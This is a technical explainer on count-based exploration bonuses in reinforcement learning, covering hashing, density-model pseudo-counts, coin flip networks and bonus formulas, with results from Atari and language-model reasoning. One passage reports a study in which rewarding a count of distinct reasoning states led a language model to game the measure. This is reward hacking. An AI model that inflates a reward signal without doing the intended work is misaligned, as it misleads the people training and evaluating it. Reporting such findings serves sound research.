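The learned code was meant to avoid the need for hand-designed features. It comes from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Here the image is 52 by 52 pixels and the middle layer has 256 units, each with a value between 0 and 1. Rounding these values gives 256 bits, which SimHash reduces to 64.

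Rounding can remove differences that the network uses to tell frames apart. If a unit has the value 0.6 for one frame and 0.7 for another, the network can use the difference to redraw both correctly, although both values round to 1. Tang and colleagues therefore added random noise of up to 0.3 to every unit during training. The noise hides small differences, so the network has to push the values for different frames far apart. A second term in the training objective pulls each value towards 0 or 1, because a unit that the network doesn't use might otherwise stay near 0.5 and flip its bit at random.

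The network also keeps learning while the agent plays, so the code for a given frame can change. The count stays under the old code, so a familiar place earns a fresh bonus. To limit this, the designers shortened the code and updated the network only every third round. A sudden rise in the bonus for familiar rooms just after an update would be a sign of this problem.

A more basic problem is that the training objective scores the redrawn picture pixel by pixel. If the key covered ten of the 2,704 pixels, it would account for less than 0.4% of the score. The walls cover far more, but the part of the network that redraws the picture can memorise them, so the code mainly has to record what varies. The skull moves all the time, whereas the key is missing only after the agent has picked it up, which is the case in very few frames early in training. Leaving the key out of the code would therefore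 barely worsen the score, while leaving out the skull would worsen it in nearly every frame of the first room. The experiment with enemy positions suggests that exploration needs nearly the opposite.

Tang and colleagues didn't test whether their code recorded the key, but they report that some bits seemed to respond to particular objects or events. The learned code also scored highest of their methods in Freeway, Frostbite and Solaris. An autoencoder can produce useful codes, but a designer who trains one has still chosen to count whatever helps it redraw the screen.

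### Hashing chains of thought

*VDSC* (2024), a method for deciding when an agent should explore, still uses hash counts with the same random projection. More recently, researchers have tried count-based bonuses in a kind of reinforcement learning where a language model receives a question, writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought) and gives a final answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes successful responses more likely. The model often settles too early on a few ways of answering, a familiar exploration problem.

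*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the method of Tang and colleagues almost unchanged. The observation was the hidden states of the model's last layer, which are the numbers the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). *CDE* condensed the states for the question and response into a single list by taking the state of one of the last two tokens or averaging the states of all the tokens. Random projection turned this list into a code, and the response received β/√n on top of the reward for a correct answer.

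Most responses ended up with the same hash code or neighbouring ones, so almost nothing counted as new, whereas with exact screen frames almost everything does. Once thousands of responses share a count, an original argument gets about the same tiny bonus as a routine one.

Dai and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of numbers cannot describe a long chain of thought well enough. Their experiment supports this only in part, because they report neither the length of the hash code nor any results with other lengths. According to the SimHash formula, a longer code would have separated more of the responses, though perhaps by trivial differences in wording. They also don't report the accuracy of the model trained with hash counts, so it is unknown how much its performance suffered.

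They then replaced the counts with two other signals. The first rewards responses to which the model assigned low probability, and it raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. For the second, they trained several estimates of the expected reward on different samples of the data and added a bonus where the estimates disagreed. With sixteen estimates, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.6. These gains support the replacement signals but are not evidence about hashing.

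### Counting answers instead

A designer who can't find a good code for the reasoning can count final answers instead. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count how often the model has given each final answer to each question, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. Even with many samples, the models produced fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so an ordinary table can hold the counts. An answer seen N times earns a bonus proportional to 1/√N, up to a fixed maximum.

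A model could earn this bonus by attaching an odd answer to the same reasoning, so Song and colleagues exclude the answer from the update and train only the reasoning that leads to it.

Song and colleagues trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters on competition mathematics. The plain bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions, but it didn't consistently improve their test results. Song and colleagues suspect that the usual formula, 1/√N, is wrong for the task. In a game of chance, it measures how uncertain an average still is, but a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so one check removes all the uncertainty. The bonus still rewards the model for repeating an answer already known to be wrong.

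Their remedy was to subtract a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus on its first three appearances, nothing on the fourth and a penalty after that. This version improved test results for both models.

Counting answers is very coarse, since a sound proof and a lucky guess share a count if they end in the same number. It also works only on tasks with short answers that a program can compare.

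Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, define states within the chain of thought instead. The full state is all the text so far, so no state ever occurs twice. They therefore treat two points in the text as the same state if the last few tokens are identical, and they count the distinct states in one response. Rewarding this count directly led to reward hacking, because training raised the count without the better exploration it was supposed to measure. They ended up rewarding longer attempts at unsolved questions and penalizing repetition, and they report an average gain of 4.4% on tasks like those in training.

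### Measuring novelty without a count

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, consider counts unsuitable for a space as large as language. They too average the last layer's hidden states over the response and randomly project the result, in this case to 512 numbers. But they keep the numbers instead of reducing them to signs, and apply E3B's formula, which gives a high bonus to a vector that points in a rare direction.

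Keeping only the signs can hide small differences between responses. Suppose nine responses have the list (1, 0) and a tenth has (1, 0.1). The angle between the two lists is less than 6°, so a 16-bit hash code would be the same for both about 60% of the time. With λ, the small constant in the formula, set to 0.01, the tenth response gets a novelty of 1.11, while another copy of (1, 0) would get 0.11. The formula gives a small difference a lot of weight if the earlier responses didn't vary in that direction. The crowding that Dai and colleagues saw may therefore be due as much to the hashing as to the hidden states, although the two papers used different models and different ways of comparing responses.

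Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without any training. They drew a large pool of responses from a model, picked responses one at a time for novelty, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this took over 50% fewer checks than random picking on four mathematics and programming benchmarks. With the weakest models, it took as many checks as random picking or more, presumably because their hidden states describe the responses less well. The measure also failed to help when the pool came from very random sampling, possibly because incoherent text also looks novel.

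They then added the measure to the reward when training a 7-billion-parameter model. On 30 competition problems, this model was as likely to produce at least one correct answer in 80 responses as an ordinarily trained model was in 256.

In training, however, the novelty calculation restarts with every batch and compares a response only with the others to the same question in that batch. A line of reasoning that the model has tried in every earlier batch still counts as new if it is rare in the current one.

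## Deriving a pseudo-count from a density model

With hash codes, a visit to one observation counts either fully towards another or not at all. With the pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues, a visit can count partially, because the pseudo-counts come from a density model's probabilities instead of a table of counts.

### Two equations with two unknowns

The simplest pseudo-count is a frame's probability multiplied by the number of frames so far. If the model is a table of exact frequencies, this gives the visit count. But a model of a whole screen multiplies the probabilities of many pixels, so even a familiar frame can have a tiny probability and a count near zero. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which counts features of the state instead of frames, reports that this product usually gives lower counts than the method of Bellemare and colleagues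 and leads to worse performance.

The pseudo-count method measures how much a density model's probability for a frame changes when the model trains on that frame. The probability rises sharply if the frame is new, but hardly changes if the model has already trained on a thousand similar frames.

Let p be the model's current probability for a frame, and p′ its probability for the same frame after training on it once more. Bellemare and colleagues assume that a pseudo-count N̂ and a total n̂ lie behind both numbers:

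p = N̂ / n̂  and  p′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation treats the probability as the frame's share of all visits. The second says that one more sight of the frame adds one to its count and one to the total. Substituting N̂ = p·n̂ into the second equation gives p′(n̂ + 1) = p·n̂ + 1, so n̂ = (1 − p′)/(p′ − p). Multiplying by p gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose the agent has been in a state 3 times in 10 steps, and the model only records frequencies. Then p = 3/10 and p′ = 4/11. The numerator is 3/10 × 7/11, the denominator is 4/11 − 3/10 = 7/110, and the result is 3, the true count. The formula also works for a model that starts with imaginary visits. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies it to a model of four possible observations that starts with one imaginary visit to each, and gets the true count plus one.

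For whole frames, it is easier to work with logarithms. The prediction gain is log p′ − log p, and when p′ is small the pseudo-count is close to

1 / (e^(prediction gain) − 1)

If seeing a frame once more doubles the probability the density model assigns to it, the frame's pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises by 1%, the pseudo-count is about 100.

Prediction gain also connects counting with older work on curiosity-like rewards. That work often used information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts the weights in a mixture of models. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of suitable models, information gain is at most prediction gain, which is at most 1/N̂. A high pseudo-count therefore guarantees that the model has little left to learn from the frame.

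### A frame that is familiar before the first visit

A density model can generalise to the wrong frames. For example, an agent whose screen has two pixels, each either 0 or 1, might have seen 50 frames of (0,0), 50 of (1,1) and none of (0,1). A model that treats the pixels as independent estimates a frame's probability by multiplying how often each pixel has had its value, so it gives (0,1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

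Each value has occurred in half of the frames, so the model gives the unseen frame (0,1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After one sight of it, the first pixel has been 0 in 51 of 101 frames, and the second has been 1 in 51 of 101. This makes p′ = (51/101)², or about 0.255, and the pseudo-count is

0.25 × 0.745 / 0.00498 ≈ 37

The two familiar frames have the same p and p′, so their pseudo-count is also 37. With the bonus formula from the maze example, (0,1) earns only 0.008 on its first appearance instead of 0.5, a reduction of more than 98%.

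The fault disappears if the model predicts the second pixel from the first. In the 50 frames where the first pixel was 0, the second was never 1, so (0,1) has a probability and a pseudo-count of zero.

| Frame | True count | Pseudo-count, independent pixels | Pseudo-count, second pixel predicted from first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 50 | 37 | 50 |
| (1,1) | 50 | 37 | 50 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 37 | 0 |
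| (1,0) | 0 | 37 | 0 |

The density model in the 2016 experiments is called CTS, after its prediction algorithm, context tree switching. It works on frames reduced to 42 by 42 pixels and eight levels of grey. It predicts each pixel from up to four of its immediate neighbours, with separate statistics for each screen position, and multiplies the 1,764 probabilities together. CTS can detect a new combination of adjacent pixels, such as an unfamiliar shape. But one pixel can affect the prediction of a distant one only through a chain of neighbours. If the background between them never changes, the chain carries no information and the model treats the two pixels as independent.

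So the pseudo-count can be too high when distant pixels appear in a new combination. Suppose the agent has taken the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in many episodes, but has always died on the way back to the doors. The model has been trained on many frames with the figure beside a door, and on many with the key gone. The first frame that shows both could then have a high pseudo-count, although the agent has just done something new and important. A designer can look for this fault by logging the pseudo-count the first time a known event occurs and checking that it is close to zero.

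### What the density model has to do

Bellemare and colleagues call a model learning-positive if training on a frame never lowers the probability the model assigns to that frame. If training did lower it, p′ would be less than p, the formula would give a negative count, and computing the bonus would mean taking the square root of a negative number.

If p′ equals p and neither is zero, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. That makes sense for a frame the model already predicts perfectly. But a model that has stopped learning has p′ = p for every frame, including frames the agent has never seen, so the bonus would disappear everywhere.

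The model also has to learn at the right speed. Take a simple model that, after each observation, moves the probability of the observed state a fraction α of the way towards 1 and the probabilities of all other states the same fraction towards 0. Then p′ − p = α(1 − p) and 1 − p′ = (1 − α)(1 − p), so the formula reduces to

N̂ = p(1/α − 1)

The step size α alone determines how the pseudo-count grows. If α is 1/n at the nth observation, the model records exact frequencies and the pseudo-count equals the true count. The table shows the pseudo-count under other step sizes for a state that makes up 30% of all observations, with p fixed at 0.3.

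| Observations so far | True count | N̂ with α = 1/n | N̂ with α = n^(−2/3) | N̂ with α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

With a step size of n^(−2/3), the model still converges to the right probabilities, but each new observation moves it too far. The pseudo-count falls further behind the true count over time, and after a million observations it is a hundred times too small. With a constant step size, the pseudo-count stops growing, so the bonus never fades. Bellemare and colleagues note that such pseudo-counts may still be useful but aren't comparable to real counts.

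Their limit theorem gives two conditions under which the pseudo-count eventually becomes a constant multiple of the true count. In the long run, the model's probability for a state must settle into a fixed ratio to the state's actual frequency. The rise in that probability after one more visit must also settle into a fixed, positive ratio to the rise in the actual frequency. The multiple can differ from state to state. For the familiar frames in the two-pixel example, it is three quarters, which is why their pseudo-count is about 37 after 50 visits.

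The theorem doesn't rule out the error with (0,1), because that frame has a true count of zero, which leaves the ratio of pseudo-count to true count undefined. The theorem covers states the agent keeps visiting, but an exploration bonus matters most in states the agent has rarely or never visited.

### Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge

Bellemare and colleagues first tested their pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game where the player moves a chicken across a busy road. A fixed script made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk upwards for 250,000, then repeat both. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times.

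The pseudo-count for the top was almost zero when the chicken first reached it. It then grew roughly in line with the number of visits and stayed below the pseudo-count for the start, as it should. The model worked even though the cars were in different positions at each crossing and the chicken's behaviour changed suddenly at times.

Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and their ratio also differed from the real ratio. The cars may partly explain the low values. If ten pixels vary independently and each has taken each of its two values in 50 of 100 frames, every frame has a pseudo-count of about 10. Any one detail, such as the chicken's position, has then occurred 50 times, but the pseudo-count is lower because the other details keep changing.

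The pseudo-count for the top also rose slightly during the second waiting period, although the chicken never went there. Bellemare and colleagues explain that frames of the two events share some structure. This increase without a visit is a mild form of the two-pixel error.

With a bonus based on these imperfect counts, the agent still visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million frames, while the agent without a bonus visited only two. The experimenters read the room numbers from the game's memory, which the agent couldn't see. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million.

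The score was not due to the density model alone. The agent also used a mixed Monte Carlo update, which combines the usual step-by-step estimates with the total reward that actually followed each action. Without this update, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than an agent with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated.

### Does a better density model explore better?

CTS is a crude image model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, working from the top left of the image to the bottom right. The program has to evaluate the model twice and update it once at every step, so the paper uses a much smaller version than usual. This version predicts each pixel from those no more than three rows or columns away, a larger neighbourhood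 than the four pixels CTS uses, but it still leaves out combinations of distant pixels.

The agent with PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than the agent with CTS in 52 of 57 Atari games. The results were more mixed in the seven games with the rarest rewards. The table gives the maximum scores within 150 million frames, averaged over three runs.

| Game | CTS | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 31.7 | 31.7 |
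| Gravitar | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 82 | 1,356 |

PixelCNN did clearly better in four games but worse in Montezuma's Revenge, the game that made pseudo-counts famous. The exact differences are uncertain because each game had only three runs. Ostrovski and colleagues still conclude that a more accurate model gives a more useful bonus.

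Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether PixelCNN's whole advantage over CTS came from sharing weights across the screen. PixelCNN uses the same weights everywhere, so what it learns in one corner also applies in the others. They built a version of CTS that shares its statistics in the same way. In easier games, the modified CTS did about as little harm as PixelCNN, but in Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture it did as badly as the original CTS. Sharing alone therefore doesn't account for PixelCNN's success in those three games.

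The two models turn probabilities into counts differently, so the comparison still doesn't isolate model quality. PixelCNN trained most reliably with a constant learning rate, so its prediction gain doesn't shrink as the theory requires. The gain can also be negative when an update overshoots. Ostrovski and colleagues set negative gains to zero and multiplied the rest by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of training steps so far.

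With this correction, two frames that are equally new to the model get very different pseudo-counts if the agent finds one much later than the other. Suppose seeing a frame once more multiplies its probability by about 2.7, a prediction gain of 1. The uncorrected pseudo-count would be about 0.6. The corrected one is about 1,000 at step 10,000 and about 10,000 at step one million. Part of the decline in the bonus therefore follows a schedule the designers chose, regardless of what the agent has visited.

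Even with this correction, PixelCNN's bonus never fully disappears, because the model keeps adjusting to recent frames. Large changes on the screen, such as entering another room, continue to produce a small bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept returning to one side of a room with a torch, although there was nothing to collect there. Ostrovski and colleagues regard these lasting bonuses as useful milestones, although they are counting errors by the standard of the original theory.

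In the hardest games, the agent progressed quickly when it had both the bonus from PixelCNN, a better density model, and the mixed Monte Carlo update, but neither made much difference alone.

### When a whole room shares one probability

*Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) examines density models that can't tell certain states apart. A model that always gives two states the same probability, and changes both probabilities by the same amount, in effect groups them. The formula then gives every state in the group a pseudo-count higher than the count for the whole group.

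The maze of two nine-square rooms shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model learns how often the agent is in each room and divides that probability equally among the room's squares. The agent has spent 90 steps in the first room and 10 in the second. A square in the first room then has p = 0.9/9 = 0.1 and p′ = (91/101)/9 ≈ 0.1001, so its pseudo-count is 818, even though the agent has taken only 100 steps altogether. A square in the second room has a pseudo-count of 11.

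The problem is worse at the start of training. As long as the agent has seen only the first room, the model assigns every square there a probability of exactly 1/9, and another visit doesn't change it. Since p′ = p, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero, even on squares the agent has never reached, so the bonus doesn't help the agent find the key.

The cause is the second of the two original equations, which adds one visit to one state. This model spreads each visit over nine squares, so the probability of the visited square rises only slightly, and the formula then gives a large pseudo-count, as if the square had been visited many times. Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected formula in which the total grows by the size of the group. It gives each square the count of its room, but the program has to update the density model twice at every step.

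In MBIE-EB, the algorithm with the theoretical guarantee, a count that is too low raises the bonus and makes the agent explore for longer than necessary, but a count that is too high lowers the bonus and can make exploration fail altogether. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that a larger β can compensate for counts that are too high, as long as the error has a known limit.

In a grid world of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner, an agent using pseudo-counts from the room model failed completely with some settings, whereas an agent with exact counts usually did fairly well. The pseudo-count agent needed a high rate of random actions, because its bonus drew it towards other rooms but didn't help it move around inside one. With suitable settings, however, it collected more reward than the exact-count agent in the first 10,000 steps, since it didn't have to try every action on every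 square. The corrected formula made no noticeable difference in these tests, so the overcounting may matter less in practice than the choice to group squares by room.

### Checking pseudo-counts against true counts

Nobody knows the exact correct count in Atari games. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) used a simpler environment where a true count could be kept. The agent moved around a 42-by-42 grid, and the bonus methods received only a picture of the grid.

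After 100,000 steps, PixelCNN gave about the same bonus to states the agent had visited once and states it had visited 25 times, though the second group should have received a fifth as much. The size of the bonuses was also wrong, which is not surprising given the artificial schedule. Random network distillation, Burda and colleagues' method, gives a bonus where one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. It did better on average, but its bonuses varied widely. The results were similar in image-based versions of Taxi, a small game about picking up a passenger, where all the methods learned from the same kind of random play.

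Lobel and colleagues' coin flip network was the most accurate method in these tests. Each time the agent sees a state, the program flips 20 coins, records each result as 1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the picture. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for a state seen n times is the average of the n results for each coin. The square of this average is 1 after one visit and tends to shrink with more visits as the results cancel, with an expected value of 1/n. Averaging the squares over all 20 coins and taking the square root gives an estimate of 1/√n.

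This method needs no probabilities and therefore no learning-positive model. It can also train on the same frame many times, whereas the density formula assumes exactly one update per visit. But for a frame unlike any in the training data, the network tends to output values close to zero, which imply a very high count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. The program also has to store the states it has seen. If the store is too small, it drops familiar states, which can later look new again. The Montezuma's Revenge experiments stored 20 million frames and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory.

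In that game, the coin flip network, PixelCNN and random network distillation performed about equally well. More accurate counting didn't give the agent a clear advantage, at least in the standard version. But when the experimenters made the game more random, the coin flip network outperformed random network distillation.

Researchers now often derive pseudo-counts without density models. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) derives an estimate of 1/n from a network trained on random targets. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) describes density models as impractical for training language models on human preferences and uses a coin flip network to count prompts and responses. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) also uses a coin flip network, to count a language model's internal states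 as it reasons, because density models can take a lot of computation to keep up to date.

### Where the similarity comes from

A coin flip network also has to generalise, and the designer still has to choose the network and its input. Lobel and colleagues analyse a simple linear version and find that it counts how much of each principal component has appeared in the data. A new state made up of familiar components therefore gets a high count. If every state has a component of its own, the method gives ordinary visit counts.

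The same formula can count very different things, depending on the density model. *Just Cluster It* (2024) notes that the definition of a pseudo-count doesn't in principle depend on any particular state representation. Ostrovski and colleagues observe that even hash counts fit the definition, since a table of hash codes is a kind of density model. CTS treats two frames as similar if they have the same small patches of grey in the same places, while the room model treats two squares as identical if they are in the same room, even if one holds the key.

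Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of future research. They write that the choice of density model induces a metric, or measure of distance, between states, and that understanding this metric better should make it possible to tailor the model to exploration. They also say that they "did not address the question of where the generalization comes from."

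## Turning the count into a reward

A count has no effect on the agent until the training program turns it into a reward. Most count-based bonuses fit the formula

β / (N + c)ᵖ

where N is the number of earlier visits, or the pseudo-count. The exponent p controls how fast the bonus falls, and the scale β controls how large it is beside the game's own points. The constant c keeps the first bonus finite. The designer also decides whether N covers the whole of training or restarts with every episode.

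For their main experiments, Bellemare and colleagues set p = 1/2, β = 0.05 and c = 0.01, which gives the formula from the maze example, 0.05/√(N + 0.01). The first visit cuts this bonus about tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05, and it takes another 99 visits to cut it tenfold again, to 0.005. The first drop is this large because c is small. With c = 1, the bonus would be 0.05 on the first visit and 0.035 on the second, so the bonus for a new state would hardly stand out.

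A small c also makes the first bonus sensitive to errors in the density model. A pseudo-count of 0.5 instead of 0 for a new frame cuts the first bonus from 0.5 to 0.07, though the error may look negligible in a log.

### How fast the bonus should fall

Strehl and Littman's bonus falls as 1/√N because the error in an average shrinks at that rate. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that a bonus that falls as a higher power of 1/N can't have MBIE-EB's guarantee. Their proof uses two slot machines. One pays out at random, and the other pays a fixed, known amount slightly below the first machine's average.

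Suppose a random machine pays one point half of the time and a fixed machine always pays 0.45. After n plays of the random machine, the agent adds a bonus of 1/n to its observed average, then plays whichever machine looks better. About 21% of the time, the random machine will pay out 10 times or fewer in its first 25 plays. If it pays out exactly 10 times, its average plus the bonus is 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44, so the agent switches to the fixed machine. It never switches back, because it learns nothing more about the random one. A bonus of 1/√n would have been 0.20, enough to keep the agent playing the better machine.

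A larger β delays this mistake but doesn't rule it out, because the two machines can be closer in value. For every β and every exponent above 1/2, there is a task in which the agent has a more than 15% chance of staying worse than the best policy, by a fixed margin, for an unlimited number of steps.

Kolter and Ng nevertheless defend a 1/N bonus by a different standard. A Bayesian agent starts with beliefs about how the environment might work and updates them as it goes. The ideal Bayesian agent maximises the reward it expects over the next H steps, so it investigates something only if the knowledge can pay for itself in that time. Nobody can compute this ideal except in very simple tasks. A bonus of 2H²/(1 + n), however, brings the agent within ε of it at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number grows as

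|S||A|H⁶ / ε²

The standard bound for algorithms like MBIE-EB grows as |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³. With 1,000 states and an ε of 0.1, the Bayesian bound is 10,000 times smaller, although the two bounds measure distance to different targets. A Bayesian agent may never find the best policy. With only a few plays left, giving up on the random machine could be the right decision.

For an agent that learns a game, the stricter standard seems closer to what the designer wants. The designer judges the finished agent, so points lost during training hardly matter, but a route the agent never finds may matter a lot.

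Prediction gain can also serve as the bonus. It is roughly ln(1 + 1/N̂) when the density model's probabilities are small, so it soon falls like 1/N. The table omits β and c.

| Pseudo-count | 1/√N | 1/N | Prediction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Bellemare and colleagues concluded from Kolter and Ng's theorem that bonuses based on prediction gain explore too little. They then compared all three formulas, and an agent without a bonus, on 60 Atari games. They trained the agents with A3C, an algorithm that learns from several copies of the game in parallel. They tuned β separately for each formula and arrived at 0.01 each time.

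Prediction gain did well at first, but the three bonuses were about level by 50 million frames. By 200 million frames, 1/√N had moved ahead of both prediction gain and no bonus, while 1/N did poorly. These results agree with the theory but may have a different cause. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that 1/N drops too abruptly from a large reward to a small one, and the table above is consistent with this. Between pseudo-counts of 0.01 and 1, the 1/N bonus loses 99% of its value and prediction gain only 85%. After that the two are nearly equal, so the speed of the later decline can't explain why 1/N did worse than prediction gain, which achieved decent scores in all games.

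The comparison also scores each game from 0 for the worst of the four agents to 1 for the best, so a tiny lead can count as much as a huge one. Bellemare and colleagues say the question needs more experiments.

### How large the bonus should be

Theory is of little practical help in choosing β. In Kolter and Ng's guarantee, β is 2H², or 20,000 for a horizon of 100 steps, when rewards are at most 1. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that algorithms with guarantees like MBIE-EB's often explore too much and collect little reward for a long time. Papers proposing these algorithms have therefore rarely included experiments, or have tuned the free parameters for the experiments, so the guarantee no longer applies.

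β matters only relative to the game's points, which the training program may also change. In the A3C experiments, the program added the bonus to the game's reward and then clipped the sum to the range from −1 to 1. With β at 0.01, a first visit adds a bonus of 0.1, a tenth of what the agent gets for any score of one point or more. If the agent scores a point as it reaches a new state, clipping reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, which removes the bonus.

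Small bonuses can add up over an episode. In a state with 100 earlier visits, this bonus is only 0.001, but an agent that spends 2,000 steps in such states collects a total of 2, twice the clipped reward for a key. Logging the total bonus per episode next to the clipped game reward is therefore safer than looking at the average bonus per step.

The best scale also depends on the rest of the agent. In the invisible-path game, Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the scale of the E3B bonus over a factor of ten. Going from the lowest scale to the highest raised the success rate in test episodes from 30% to 48% for an agent with a RetNet, a recent type of memory network, but lowered it from 18% to 13% for an agent with a GRU, an older type.

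### Where an episode ends

A count can last for the agent's lifetime or restart with each episode. In the nine-square room, the agent earns 4.5 for a tour of every square in the first episode. With lifetime counts, it earns only 0.045 for the same tour once it has visited each square 100 times. If the counts restart, it earns 4.5 for the tour in every episode.

With lifetime counts, the game's points therefore eventually outweigh the bonus. Episodic counts keep the agent moving, which helps it return to distant frontiers, but the bonus never stops competing with the game's points. Episodic counts also weaken Kolter and Ng's objection to a bonus that declines quickly. E3B's bonus falls roughly as 1/N within an episode, but it resets in the next one, so the agent again has a reason to visit places it had stopped visiting.

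The designer also has to decide what ends an episode. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has several lives, and some training programs end the episode when the player loses one. Bellemare and colleagues tried both settings with their A3C agent and its bonus. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, the agent averaged 142.5 points when a lost life ended the episode and 1,127 when it didn't. The best score in the second setting was 3,600.

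They call this evidence anecdotal and remark only that losing a life is very different from restarting the game. The counts probably weren't responsible, since the density model keeps its statistics from one episode to the next. More likely, the agent became too cautious. When an episode ends, the learning algorithm treats all later reward as zero. Suppose the agent expects future rewards worth 1 and a jump over the skull carries a 30% risk of death. If death ends the episode, that risk lowers the jump's expected return by 0.3, three times the bonus for a first visit. If the game continues with the next life, the agent loses much less, and the jump may be worth trying.

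### What the bonus cost in other games

Bellemare and colleagues also list A3C's scores on individual games, with and without the 1/√N bonus. The table shows some of the largest changes after 200 million frames with sticky actions, and two games in which the bonus might have helped but didn't.

| Game | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Enduro | 0 | 749 |
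| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −9 | −156 |
| Time Pilot | 7,417 | 3,816 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up and Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

Across the 58 games listed, the bonus raised the score in 30, lowered it in 27 and left it at zero in Venture. Many of the changes were small. The bonus helped most in games where plain A3C had learned almost nothing. Bellemare and colleagues counted 15 games in which plain A3C failed to score at least 50% better than random play, and 10 in which A3C with the bonus failed to do so.

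The gains didn't go mainly to the games that need exploration. Bellemare and colleagues class Kangaroo and Enduro as games where random actions explore well enough, and H.E.R.O. as hard to explore. Of the seven games they class as hard to explore with rare rewards, Freeway improved a lot, and the score on Montezuma's Revenge rose from almost nothing to 142.5. Gravitar, Private Eye and Solaris each gained about 40 points or less, Venture didn't improve, and Pitfall got worse.

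They report the same score of 142.5 for the agent whose episodes ended with each lost life, although they say the sticky-action experiments ran without that rule. The settings behind the list are therefore not entirely clear.

The results without sticky actions help separate real losses from chance. The score on H.E.R.O. again fell by more than half, from 34,881 to 15,211, and the score on Up and Down fell from 44,883 to 23,106, so these losses look real. The score on Video Pinball fell from 53,488 to 35,516 with sticky actions but rose from 68,288 to 97,373 without them, so a large change in a single game may be due to chance.

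A lower score can also be a side effect of exploring more. In Pitfall, many actions lose points, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe ordinary agents that learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start. If a bonus draws an agent into the jungle, it will lose more points unless it finds one of the few treasures. The loss of 156 points may therefore come from an agent that explored further.

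That explanation seems less likely for H.E.R.O., where the agent without a bonus was already scoring well. Perhaps the bonus distracts an agent from rewards that already show it what to do. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the reward in the invisible-path game. In one version, the agent earned 0.1 for progress along the path, which guided it towards the goal. The E3B bonus then lowered the success rate from 75% to 61% with a RetNet and from 31% to 18% with a GRU. With the original reward, the same bonus had raised the RetNet agent's rate from 16% to 56%.

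NovelD did much less harm than E3B. With the RetNet, its success rate was 78%, slightly above the rate without a bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing of the rewards. E3B gives a bonus at every step, so it constantly interferes with the game's guidance, while NovelD gives one only for first visits within an episode.

In another version, the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. The best strategy stayed the same, but without a bonus every agent learned to stop exploring and none reached the goal. Adding either bonus fixed this for the agents with memory, and the RetNet agent's success rate returned to about 55%. A bonus can therefore help when a game's guidance is bad, even though it distracts the agent when the guidance is good, and the designer may not know in advance which kind a new game provides.

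### How a bonus changes the best behaviour

Even a perfectly trained agent can end up playing worse because of a bonus, since the bonus can change which policy earns the most in total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this can happen. They showed that a designer can safely add one kind of reward, now called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from state s to state s′ the program pays

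γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

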